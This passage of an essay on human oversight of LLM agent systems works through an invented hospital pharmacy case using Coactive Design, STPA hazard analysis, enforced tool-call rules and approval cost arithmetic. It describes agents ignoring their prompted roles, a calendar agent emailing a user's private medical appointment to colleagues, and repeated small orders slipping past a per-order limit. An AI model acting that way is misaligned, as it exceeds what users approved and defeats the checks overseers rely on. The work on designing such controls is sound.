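Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed Coactive Design for people who work with robots, and described it in a 2014 paper of that name. They argue that designers pay too much attention to how much a machine can do alone and too little to how people and machines can support each other. Their main tool is an interdependence analysis table. To fill it in, the designer splits the work into subtasks, lists the abilities each subtask needs, and rates every team member first as the one doing the subtask and then as a supporter.

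A performer may be able to do all of the subtask reliably, do all of it less reliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. A supporter's help may be necessary, make the result more reliable, make the work more efficient, or be impossible. The designer then derives requirements of three kinds from these ratings:

- **Observability:** what team members must be able to see of each other's state and knowledge of the task.
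- **Predictability:** what they must be able to expect of each other's actions when they plan their own.
- **Directability:** how they must be able to influence each other's behaviour.

Here is a simplified table for three of the hospital's subtasks. The ratings and times are invented.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support it | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
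| Convert the dose for a substitute drug | Substitution agent, not fully reliably | Pharmacist, for reliability | Both strengths, the conversion and its source | The old entry stays until she decides | She can accept, refuse or choose another drug |
| Set the quantity of an order | Ordering agent, not fully reliably | Officer or pharmacist, for reliability | Usual quantity, current stock and expected use | Orders of at least five times the usual quantity always wait | The officer can approve, correct or refuse |
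| Write to a supplier | Ordering agent, not fully reliably | Officer, for reliability | The draft and the order it concerns | Drafts leave at 11:00 and 15:00 | The officer can edit or delete a draft before then |

The dose and quantity rows lead to the two approvals the hospital has already specified. The email row leads to a review in which the officer can still hold back a draft. If she is busy, the emails go out anyway, so the designer has accepted a weaker check in exchange for fewer delays.

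The email row covers an action that the analysis of responsibility gaps missed. This table starts from the work, so it includes the emails even if nobody supervises them, and the designer has to ask who could supervise them. The table will still omit a subtask if nobody thinks to list it.

The table also lets the designer compare ways of dividing the work. For example, the pharmacist could convert the dose herself instead of agreeing with the agent's figure, while the agent looks up the strengths and warns her if its own result differs. This might catch more errors but would probably take longer than three minutes.

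The table was not enough to identify the control points, however. In all three rows an agent could finish the subtask alone, so human help counts as optional in the table. The hospital requires the pharmacist's approval because a wrong dose can hurt a patient, but the table has no column for harm. It doesn't record time either, so it doesn't show that the pharmacist has too little time to check the quantity of every order.

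The best-known evidence for the method comes from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Johnson's team used Coactive Design and came first of 26 teams. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the engineers' skill. Operating one robot is also quite different from approving requests from several software agents between other duties.

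### When an agent does not keep to its role

These models describe what agents should do, and the early methods largely assumed that programmers could make them do it. *Specifying Roles within Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* describes the field's aim as predictable, reliable and stable systems. Mylopoulos (2019), who co-developed Tropos, writes in his lecture slides that software agents must be "completely prescribed during implementation". Wooldridge and colleagues exclude systems with true conflict between their parts.

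A language-model agent often receives its role as text in a prompt. The instruction "never change a substitution without the pharmacist's approval" makes the agent more likely to ask first, but does not guarantee it. An agent that makes ten changes a day and asks first 99% of the time would make an unapproved change about once every ten days. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month would be about 95%. Real failures may well cluster around certain unusual cases, which would make them harder to find in a short test.

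The objection applies to some methods more than others. Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge later extended Gaia to open systems, where agents may not share the same goals, and in Moise+ agents can fail to meet their obligations. But specifying an obligation in any notation doesn't ensure that an agent will meet it.

The usual reply is that software outside the agent can enforce the permissions. Ge and colleagues describe a prototype called AgenticRei, which reduces each tool call to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "ordering agent, change, substitution". It checks these against explicit rules without consulting the model, then returns a decision and any duties that follow from the action. Even if the ordering agent ignored its prompt, it would be unable to change the entry. On this view, the role models are still useful as a source of rules, even if the agents don't follow them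 reliably. AgenticRei is not ready for a hospital, because it only simulates checking an agent's credentials and its developers are still working on connecting it to production systems.

I think this reply succeeds for safety properties but not for liveness properties.

A gate can block a forbidden tool call, but it can't make an agent take a required action. If the stock agent never notes that a drug is running short, there is no tool call to block and no request to review. A timer could raise an alarm when an expected report is missing, but it wouldn't detect that a report delivered on time had left out a drug.

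A gate also does not check the content of a permitted request. Ge and colleagues give an example from ZipperGen, a tool that checks a workflow's structure before running it. A workflow could pass those checks and still use the wrong convention for its arithmetic. In the hospital, the ordering agent could follow every step correctly and still send the pharmacist a wrong dose conversion. The gate would hold the request until she decided, but the patient's safety would depend on whether she noticed the error.

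### What designers build in practice

Recent surveys suggest that designers use roles widely but seldom to give people authority. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 106 papers, most of them found through searches that ended in 2024. Nearly half the systems they describe generate code. The table shows how often four of the 16 design patterns appear; a system can use more than one.

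| Pattern | Papers (of 106) |
|---|---|
| Agents have distinct roles | 49 |
| An agent reviews its own work | 36 |
| An agent reviews another agent's work | 14 |
| A person reviews the agents' work and gives feedback | 5 |

The figure for human review is probably somewhat low. AgileGen, for example, asks users to confirm the expected behaviour of an application before building it, but is not among the five. The pattern also covers feedback in general, so the figure doesn't measure how many systems would stop and wait for a person's approval.

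Designers' reasons for their structures help explain the low number. Cai and colleagues found that designers wanted to improve the quality of generated code in 51 papers, to imitate the way people solve such tasks in 31, and to manage computing resources better in 29. Security was a reason in only three, and none of the eight categories of reasons concerns accountability or human control. Designers seem to use roles more to make systems easier to maintain than to assign authority. Of the 53 papers concerned with modularity, which lets developers change one part without disturbing the rest, 36 used distinct roles, compared with 13 of the other 53.

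Where people do take part, they may act more as customers than as supervisors. In one system, AISD, the draft specification saved results to a file, and the user asked for a graphical display instead. Such feedback is useful for deciding what to build, but stopping a harmful action is a different job. Giving people this role makes some sense for code, which developers can test and discard before anyone uses it. A hospital that copied the design would be using a structure made for work that is much easier to undo.

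Escalation can also work without a person. FixAgent first tries a simple repair and, if that fails its tests, brings in more agents and tools until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. Cai and colleagues advise designers who imitate human work to define the handoffs, the checks and when to ask a person. In the hospital, the system should send an unresolved dose to the pharmacist rather than to a fourth agent.

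Separating roles can still improve checking between agents. In OptiGuide, one agent writes code, another reviews it, and a third runs it only after the reviewer clears it. Across 100 coding tasks, separate writing and reviewing agents detected unsafe code better than a single agent doing both jobs. This supports the ban on combining the orderer and reviewer roles, although the reviewer in that test was another agent.

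The survey by Ge and colleagues is more recent and covers more kinds of agent software. Far more of its papers deal with architecture (127) and testing (215) than with requirements. It describes several ways to turn professional duties into instructions for agents. In one, Hagar and Diakopoulos translated journalists' commitments into configuration files with instructions for an agent to keep its sources and pause at important ambiguities. They compared different configurations over three runs of one task. This is enough to show that the wording changed the agent's behaviour, but not that it would do so reliably.

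Everyday instructions are often less complete than a Gaia schema. Ge and colleagues cite Wen's study of 878 written skills for cybersecurity agents, only 19% of which contained signs of a worked example. For six of the skills, Wen had to recover missing details from the accompanying code to build even a first check. A pharmacist who wanted to know what the ordering agent may do could face the same problem if part of the answer is in a prompt and the rest is in code she can't read.

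Ge and colleagues also find stronger evidence for individual mechanisms than for combinations of them. The hospital would need a review screen, a schedule of checks and an authorisation policy, because each handles a different part of supervision, but its designers can't assume that parts tested separately will work together. For instance, if the policy identifies a substitution by drug name and the review screen identifies it by database entry, the pharmacist's approval of one strength could also let another through.

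## Finding control points through hazard analysis

Parts that each work as designed can still cause an accident together, as the hospital's review screen and authorisation policy could. Safety engineers look for such accidents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the method covers unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts, and gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors in its legs detected touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention this signal, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken.

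STPA has four steps. The analyst lists losses and hazards, models who controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe, and works out why a person or program might issue them. The analyst applies these steps to both people and software, so the pharmacist's approval gets as much scrutiny as the agent's tool call.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury, wasted money or leaked information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. It has to be something the designers can influence. The hospital cannot keep a supplier's factory open, but it can decide how to prepare for a shortage. Its list might look like this (the example is invented, as before):

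| Hazard | Loss it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H-1: The prescribing system offers a wrong drug or dose | A patient comes to harm |
| H-2: A ward runs out of a drug that its patients need | A patient comes to harm |
| H-3: The hospital has ordered more of a drug than it can use | The hospital wastes money |
| H-4: A message to a supplier contains confidential information | Outsiders learn something private |

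None of these hazards mentions an agent or a mistake. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes this early because analysts then overlook others. If H-1 read "the substitution agent miscalculates a dose", it would exclude cases where the agent calculates the dose correctly but a person then changes it to a wrong one. They also suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards.

H-4 brings in the supplier emails, which the analysis of responsibility gaps missed.

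### The control structure

A control structure is a model of who can command what, and what information they get back. Analysts usually draw it with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the hospital's diagram, the pharmacist and the procurement officer are at the top, above the ordering agent, which commands the prescribing, purchasing and email systems. The stock, supplier and substitution agents are drawn to one side because they supply information but command nothing.

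| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Accept or refuse a substitution, or choose another drug | Both drugs and strengths, the dose conversion, the wards, the source of each figure |
| Procurement officer | Approve, correct or refuse a large order; edit or delete an email draft | Usual quantity, current stock, expected use, the draft |
| Ordering agent | Change a substitution, place an order, send an email | Current database entry, suppliers' confirmations and replies |
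| Doctor | Prescribe a drug | The patient's condition |

In the model, the pharmacist has a way to refuse a substitution, but the agent will not necessarily comply with her refusal. The model therefore suits language-model agents, which may not keep to their roles.

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure can by itself expose flaws, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component. In the hospital, a doctor may notice that a substitute drug works badly, but the pharmacist never hears about it and has no way of knowing when the usual drug is back in stock.

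### Why missing feedback leads to wrong commands

Every controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of whatever it controls. A person has a mental model, while a program may have a variable that records whether an aircraft is on the ground. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces the lander's crash to a false touchdown signal, which produced a wrong process model and led the software to disable the thrusters. The rule to shut down the engines after landing was sensible, but the wrong model caused the software to apply it in the air.

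Missing feedback can have the same effect. In a flight simulator at the University of Graz, the brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas consider it better to add the missing movement than to train the pilots or buy stronger pedals. Likewise, if a pharmacist accepts a wrong dose because the screen leaves out the strength, a course on careful checking won't solve the problem.

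A designer can work out what feedback each controller needs by asking what information its responsibilities require and where that information will come from. This is harder for a language-model agent than for a brake controller, whose process model consists of variables that an engineer can list. The designer can specify what information the agent receives, but not how the agent will use it.

### Testing "change a substitution"

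A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller can fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or stop too soon. For each unsafe control action, the analyst writes down the controller, which of the four ways applies, the action, the context and the hazard. The context must describe the real situation, because the analyst lists the controller's mistaken beliefs about it as causes in the next step.

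| Type | Unsafe control action by the ordering agent | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not change the entry when the usual drug has run out and a suitable substitute is in stock | H-2 |
| Given | The agent changes the entry when the new vials are twice as strong and the dose conversion is wrong | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent changes the entry before the substitute has reached the wards | H-2 |
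| Wrong duration | The agent leaves the substitution in force after the substitute has run out and the usual drug has returned | H-2 |

The pharmacist's existing approval covers the wrong dose conversion, and it could also cover the early change if her screen showed whether the substitute had arrived. But her approval can't help if the agent never proposes a substitution, so the hospital needs a trigger outside the agent. For example, ordinary software could alert her when a drug has less than a day's stock left and no order or substitution is pending. The stock count should come from the pharmacy's own records, because the stock agent may have missed the shortage.

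The risk that a substitution lasts too long is a reason to review it when the usual drug is available again. The hospital began with one control point for substitutions and now has reasons to use three.

In STPA, analysts complete every part of the analysis even where a safeguard exists, because they consider the worst case, in which the safeguard may fail. They therefore record the wrong dose as an unsafe control action even though the pharmacist is supposed to catch it.

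Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Even if they are right, the claim covers only the types, and the analyst still has to think of the contexts. If nobody on the team knows that some wards measure a dose by volume, the team may not realise how dangerous a stronger vial would be.

### Testing the pharmacist's approval

The pharmacist's "accept" is also a control action, so the analyst tests it in the same way:

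- **Not given:** She does not accept a suitable substitute when the usual drug has run out (H-2).
- **Given:** She accepts a substitute when the dose conversion is wrong (H-1).
- **Wrong time:** She accepts a suitable substitute after the wards have used their last vial (H-2).
- **Wrong duration:** This does not apply, because accepting is a single act.

The cases of missing and late acceptance both show a flaw in the hospital's requirement. The system waits four hours before alerting the deputy, but wards with only two hours' stock left would run out before then. The deadline should therefore depend on how much stock the wards have left.

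The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Possible causes include a physical failure, a poor decision rule, an unsafe command from another controller and a wrong process model. Suppose the supplier offers 10 mg vials instead of the usual 5 mg. The substitution agent reads an old catalogue page that gives the strength as 5 mg, and reports that no conversion is needed. The pharmacist's screen shows 5 mg for both drugs and lists the catalogue as the source. She reads it carefully and accepts the substitution, and a nurse later gives a double dose.

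The screen met the requirement in this scenario because it showed both strengths, the conversion and the source. The problem was that she depended on the agent she was checking, as the Tropos diagram had already shown. The designer can also use the scenario to identify which figure must come from somewhere other than that agent.

Analysts must also consider a correct command that the system fails to carry out. The pharmacist might refuse a substitution, but a fault in the prescribing system could let it through anyway. She would believe the old entry was still in place unless the system showed her the change.

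The designer can now list the information she needs:

| Her responsibility | What she must know | Feedback that tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse wrong doses | The true strength of both drugs | Strengths from the hospital's own drug reference |
| Decide in time | How long the current drug will last | Hours of stock left, from the pharmacy's records |
| Make sure her decision takes effect | Which entry is now in force | Confirmation from the prescribing system |
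| End substitutions that are no longer needed | Whether the usual drug is back | A notice when the pharmacy records the delivery |

This leads to an addition to the earlier requirement:

> The request shall show both strengths from the hospital's drug reference, the hours of stock left, and whether the substitute has reached the wards. The system shall alert the deputy after four hours without a decision or when half the remaining stock time has passed, whichever comes first. After the decision, it shall show the pharmacist the entry in force. When the usual drug is back in stock, it shall prompt her to decide whether to end the substitution.

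The new reviews also take up her time, and she can do only 20 a day. STPA does not estimate how likely an unsafe action is, so the hospital can rank its findings by the severity of the losses, but it will need other methods to decide which ones she should spend time on.

### From hazards to rules for tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to produce rules that software can enforce on an agent's tool calls. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

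The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user says yes. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and reveals details of the appointment. The user had approved the move, but the agent had not asked about the email's contents.

Doshi and colleagues first list the people the system affects, including those who don't use it. They ask what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. Finally, they refine these into rules precise enough for a program to check.

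| | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | The other people at the event |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear about a change too late |
| Requirement | Emails include only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees of a change |
| Rule | Event details are private to people who are not attending, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient | One email to every attendee must directly follow each update |

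The privacy rule limits where data may flow, while the rule about notice limits the order of tool calls. Both replace wording that calls for judgement, such as "essential", with conditions a program can check, such as whether the recipient is on the list of attendees. Information derived from private data is at least as private as the original, so the agent could not get around the privacy rule by describing the treatment as "a medical visit".

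Each rule then goes into one of four tiers. The hospital's versions are invented.

| Tier | Calendar | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not flow into an email | Patient data may not flow into a supplier email |
| Require | One email per attendee after each update | One notice per affected ward after each substitution takes effect |
| Allow | The first such email to each attendee needs no confirmation | Orders below five times the usual quantity need no approval |
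| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The pharmacist decides whether a substitution takes effect |

A designer creates a human control point by assigning an action to the confirmation tier. The other tiers reduce the number of interruptions. For example, if software always blocks patient names in supplier emails, the pharmacist doesn't have to look for them.

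Rules about the sequence of actions can also solve a problem with the hospital's approval step. The agent may already have ordered the replacement drug when the pharmacist refuses the substitution. The hospital could block the order until she has decided, but the drug would then arrive later if she accepts.

Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest one cautious policy that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. This would protect the user's privacy, but an agent that has to read the calendar to find a clash could not notify anyone afterwards. They also describe less restrictive options: hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, allowing only approved templates, or asking the user to confirm only emails to people outside the organisation.

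### Labels on tools and data

The software that enforces these rules needs a record of which data is private and which tools send data outside. An information label is a tag that stays with a piece of data and records how confidential or trustworthy it is. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but MCP makes such descriptions of data and tools optional and advises programs not to trust them.

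Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for each tool's capabilities, such as reading or writing, the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A program outside the agent would check the labels before every tool call. It could block private data from reaching any tool that writes to an outside system, and ask a person when a label is "unsure". In the hospital, the substitution agent's dose conversions could be labelled "untrusted" until the software had compared them with the drug reference.

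The rule would fail if a label were wrong. If the calendar marked the medical appointment as public, the email would go out. Doshi and colleagues think developers can probably trust the labels on tools from their own organisation, but that tools from an open market would need some form of certification. When several agents share data, each transfer also has to preserve the labels.

As they describe it, their process goes from losses to requirements without STPA's steps of drawing a control structure and checking the four ways each control action could be unsafe. They therefore don't examine the user's "yes" as a control action. Doing so would have shown that the user was approving a move without any feedback about the email that would follow. Adding the text of the email to the question would give the user a chance to notice the leak.

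### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing designs in logic. Their model contains the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. They define what counts as a violation, such as private data reaching a tool that isn't allowed to receive it. Alloy's analyser then searches for a violation in all possible sequences of steps up to a chosen size.

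Without any rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email, but it found none once the rules were in place. It also found that useful sequences were still possible under the rules, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. This second result matters because blocking everything would also prevent leaks.

The search covers every case within its limits, so its result there is stronger than that of a test with a few hundred examples. If the hospital checked every sequence of up to eight steps and found no unapproved substitution, its model could still allow one in a sequence of nine steps, perhaps because two requests overlap. Alloy users accept this risk because they assume that most design errors show up in small cases.

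The proof applies to the model, not to a working calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues leave the program that would intercept real tool calls to future work. The proof also depends on correct labels. In the model, a user's confirmation makes a transfer acceptable, so a careless click counts as much as a considered decision.

Doshi and colleagues also expect users to see prompts only when a decision could cause a real loss. They have not measured this, but they plan to study notification fatigue and how many risky interactions the process finds.

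### Hazard analysis as a way to design controllers

Two of the same researchers had already used STPA on a much more ordinary product. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The chatbot had almost no safeguards beyond its prompt and those of the chat service, so there was little control structure to examine, and the researchers used the hazards to design one instead.

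With help from a language model, they identified 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and 145 possible losses. These led to 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Some were obvious, such as incorrect information. They say that without a systematic analysis they would have missed others, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

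They then considered 10 to 15 possible controllers for each hazard and worked out designs for three of the hazards. One of these was that the system had no central monitoring, and their first design for it was a dashboard with automatic alerts. They tested this design for unsafe control actions and called it naive, because nothing ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard regularly, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after too many false alarms. The revised design adds a procedure for setting up alerts, a process for finding and removing the causes of false alarms, and a named person who checks in with the operator every month.

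This example is useful because the first design already had a human control point, and the analysis showed what the operator needed for it to work, much as it did for the pharmacist. But Hong and colleagues did not build the revised monitoring or compare it with the dashboard, so there is no evidence yet that it would help operators catch more problems.

Their 50 hazards are also far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, partly because they counted inconveniences, such as poor personalisation, as losses. They report that the analysis quickly became hard to manage and warn that, without technical support, it can feel like paperwork for its own sake.

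### The cost of a full analysis

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the workload with a system of 5 components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 80 unsafe control actions. Each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, which gives 320 scenarios. At an illustrative ten minutes per scenario, an analyst would need about 53 hours for the last step alone.

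By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' arithmetic, each new control action adds 4 unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios. The number of results therefore grows in proportion to the number of control actions, although they say it can grow exponentially. Multi-agent systems take a lot of work to analyse mainly because they can have many control actions. If four agents can all hand tasks to one another, there are 12 handoffs to analyse. The actual count varies by system, since some combinations don't apply and others produce several entries.

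Leveson and Thomas view the cost more favourably, saying that every comparison found that STPA identified all the causes that older methods did and many more, with much less time and money. They developed or teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. But their claim is compatible with the complaints of Hong and colleagues, because a method can take less time and money than the alternatives for an aircraft and still take too much for a team that releases new software every week.

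### Letting a language model do part of the work

Language models could help with STPA because much of the work is repetitive. Hong and colleagues had a model examine all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. A model can also help developers who have no training in safety engineering, and it may suggest failures that they overlook because they expect their own design to work.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system from the handbook. People wrote the losses and hazards and drew the control structure, and GPT-4o produced 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios both correct and useful. Earlier studies by other researchers had found that only about half of a model's results, or fewer, were correct.

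The score for the scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One described a satellite that fails to collect scientific data because of a communication error, which is irrelevant to designing aircraft brakes, but the annotators counted all 22 as correct and useful. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data. The study also didn't measure how many dangers the model missed, which matters more for finding control points than how many of its suggestions were good.

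*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool designed mainly to prevent omissions. Ordinary code lists every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. For each combination, a model must describe an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. But the model also drafts the control structure that the code uses to make this list. If the model leaves the supplier emails out of that structure, the list will have no entries for them.

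The number of unsafe control actions the tool produced depended heavily on the model. When Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on three systems with five models, the models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since it may contain repetition, but a team that relied on a single model could easily and wrongly take a short list as a sign that the system was safe.

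Other common faults include citing safety standards that don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test. The tool checks for both. It flags words such as "adequate", so it would have caught the requirement for "adequate" support in the law firm's contract reviews. Giving the model 21 principles for this kind of work also helped, raising the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80% on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no significant difference.

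Newer models will probably do better than GPT-4o did, but someone still has to judge the results. An engineer who reads 320 generated scenarios in an afternoon may start to approve them without much thought, as a pharmacist may when asked to approve too many substitutions. Hong and colleagues worry that developers will rely on the model too much and produce a more superficial analysis. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a more formal procedure that gives scenarios a fixed structure, partly so that reviewers can find gaps instead of having to trust that a long list is complete.

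The braking study's division of labour is probably the safest: people define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure before the model adds anything. A mistake at that stage affects everything that follows, and the work often requires local knowledge. A model could suggest dozens of ways for a substitution to go wrong, but the hospital's pharmacist is more likely to know which wards measure doses by volume.

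## Deciding which actions need approval, review or escalation

Hazard analysis gives the hospital a long list of dangerous actions but no estimate of how likely each one is. Nobody has time to approve them all, so the designers have to decide which actions need a person's approval first, which go ahead and are reviewed later, and which are escalated to a person only when a trigger fires.

### Five criteria

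Designers mostly look at how severe the loss could be, whether anyone can reverse the action, how uncertain the agent's result is, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action is within the agent's authority. They can settle part of each criterion before launch.

| Criterion | What designers can fix in advance | What the running system must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst credible loss from each type of action | The drug, quantity and wards in this request |
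| Reversibility | Who can undo the action, and at what cost | Whether the supplier has already shipped |
| Uncertainty | How much doubt is enough to involve a person | How often the agent is wrong, and signs of doubt in this case |
| Data sensitivity | Which kinds of data are confidential | Whether this email contains any |
| Limits of authority | What the agent may do, and how much it may spend | How much of the budget it has already used |

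Of these criteria, uncertainty depends most on measurement. Designers can specify a threshold, but they learn how often the ordering agent is wrong only by comparing its requests with the right answers. Authority works differently, because if hospital policy lets only a pharmacist authorise a substitution, the agent needs a pharmacist's approval even if it never makes a mistake.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of evidence on agents that write software, adds two more factors: how novel the case is and whether a qualified person is available. Jarmak also warns against merging everything into one unexplained risk score. For example, a pharmacist who sees only "risk 0.7" doesn't know whether to check the dose or the delivery date.

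Severity and reversibility depend on the tool as well as the task. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ in how far a mistake spreads and how easily someone can undo it. A single mouse click is risky if it confirms a deletion. In the hospital, a tool that changes one substitution at a time limits the damage more than a general database command would. Replacing the command with the narrower tool may help more than adding another approval, and it takes none of the pharmacist's time.

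### A separate level of automation for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Their scale has ten levels, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts alone. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. The pharmacist's approval of substitutions is at level 5. The supplier emails are close to level 6, because the drafts go out at a set time unless the officer deletes them.

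For substitutions, the hospital could divide the work like this:

| Function | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Read stock levels, prices and delivery dates | Agents, without approval |
| Analysing information | Predict shortages, compare drugs, convert doses | Agents, with sources the pharmacist can check |
| Selecting an action | Choose a substitute or keep the current drug | Pharmacist |
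| Carrying it out | Update the prescribing system | Software, after her decision |

The agents can gather information freely because reading a stock count changes nothing that a patient or supplier will notice. Asking a supplier for a price is an exception. The question goes outside the hospital and could contain confidential details, so it should follow the same rules as any other email.

Analysis is harder to separate from selection. If the substitution agent compares twelve drugs and shows the pharmacist only one, she makes the final decision, but the agent has already ruled out the other eleven. She has more control if the approval request includes the next two candidates and the reasons for ranking them lower.

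Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. This order is useful because designers who consider only technical factors can overlook effects on people. For example, a pharmacist who never converts a dose herself may gradually lose the skill she needs to notice a wrong conversion.

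Some experimental evidence supports leaving selection with a person. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while a pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation, and they made smaller tracking errors than when they did everything by hand. But faster responses are not necessarily better decisions, and the results may not apply to a pharmacist with a queue of requests, whose job is very different.

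### Comparing the value of a check with its cost

The four functions tell designers which part of the work to leave to a person, but not whether a particular order deserves her attention. For that they can compare what an approval is likely to save with what it costs. They should ask for approval when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the probability that the agent's request is wrong
- d is the detection rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer notices
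- L is the avoidable loss, meaning the loss that refusing a wrong request would prevent
- c is the cost of the review and the delay.

This is an expected-value calculation, so the result is only as accurate as the four numbers in it. Suppose 2% of the ordering agent's requests are wrong and the procurement officer catches 80% of those. Each approval costs $10, of which $4 is for her time and $6 is for the delay.

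If a wrong order for an expensive drug would cost $5,000, approval is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80. That is more than the $10 it costs to ask, so the system should ask. If a wrong order would cost $300, approval is worth $4.80, so the system should go ahead without it. The break-even loss is $10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = $625.

The same arithmetic can help designers choose between approval and review. Suppose the supplier ships at 16:00 and the officer reviews the expensive orders at 15:00. She can still cancel any of them, so her review is also worth $80, but no order has to wait for her and the review costs only $4. Its net gain is therefore $76, compared with $70 for approval. If she reviewed the orders the next morning, when returning the drug would recover only $1,000, the review would be worth $16 and its net gain would fall to $12.

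The 15:00 review relies on the supplier keeping to its schedule. If more than about 9% of the orders left early, approval would be better.

### When the error rate is wrong

Designers usually know p least well, especially before launch. The table shows the value of an approval at three error rates, with the detection rate still at 80%.

| True error rate | Order with $5,000 at stake | Order with $300 at stake |
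|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $8: don't ask | $0.48: don't ask |
| 2% | $80: ask | $4.80: don't ask |
| 5% | $200: ask | $12: ask |

The decision about the expensive order is fairly safe, since it changes only if the true rate is below 0.25%, an eighth of the estimate. The decision about the cheap order changes at about 4.2%, roughly twice the estimate. The hospital should therefore focus on measuring p for orders near the break-even point.

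An average can also hide a group of riskier orders. If the agent gets 10% of orders from new suppliers wrong, approval of a $300 order from one of them is worth $24. It then makes sense to require approval for the first order from each supplier, even though most cheap orders don't need it.

Once the system is running, the hospital can estimate p × d without knowing either value separately. If the officer rightly corrects or refuses 16 of 1,000 orders, the product is 1.6%. If it later falls to 0.4%, each approval is worth less, but the officer may have stopped reading closely, so the hospital should measure her detection rate separately before it drops the approval.

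### When small losses add up

Requiring approval for fifty cheap orders, each with $300 at stake, would save an expected 50 × $4.80 = $240 and cost $500. The approvals would cost more than they save, even though the orders put $15,000 at risk in total. Adding orders together doesn't change this result as long as each needs its own decision.

The result changes if the orders share a cause of error. Suppose all fifty use the same table of pack sizes, and there is a 2% chance that the table is wrong and spoils every order. If the officer checks the table once, with the same 80% detection rate, she also saves an expected $240, but the check costs $10 instead of $500, so the control point should be at the table rather than at each order.

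Small orders can also get around a limit that applies to one order at a time. The hospital holds any order for at least five times the usual quantity of a drug. If the ordering agent fails to detect that its earlier orders went through, it could place eight ordinary orders for the same drug in one day. Each would pass, and the hospital would receive eight times the usual amount. The losses might grow faster than the number of orders, since the wards may use the first extra delivery but let the last one expire. A limit on the total ordered over several days would catch the repeated orders, and ordinary software can calculate that total.

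### When no money value is defensible

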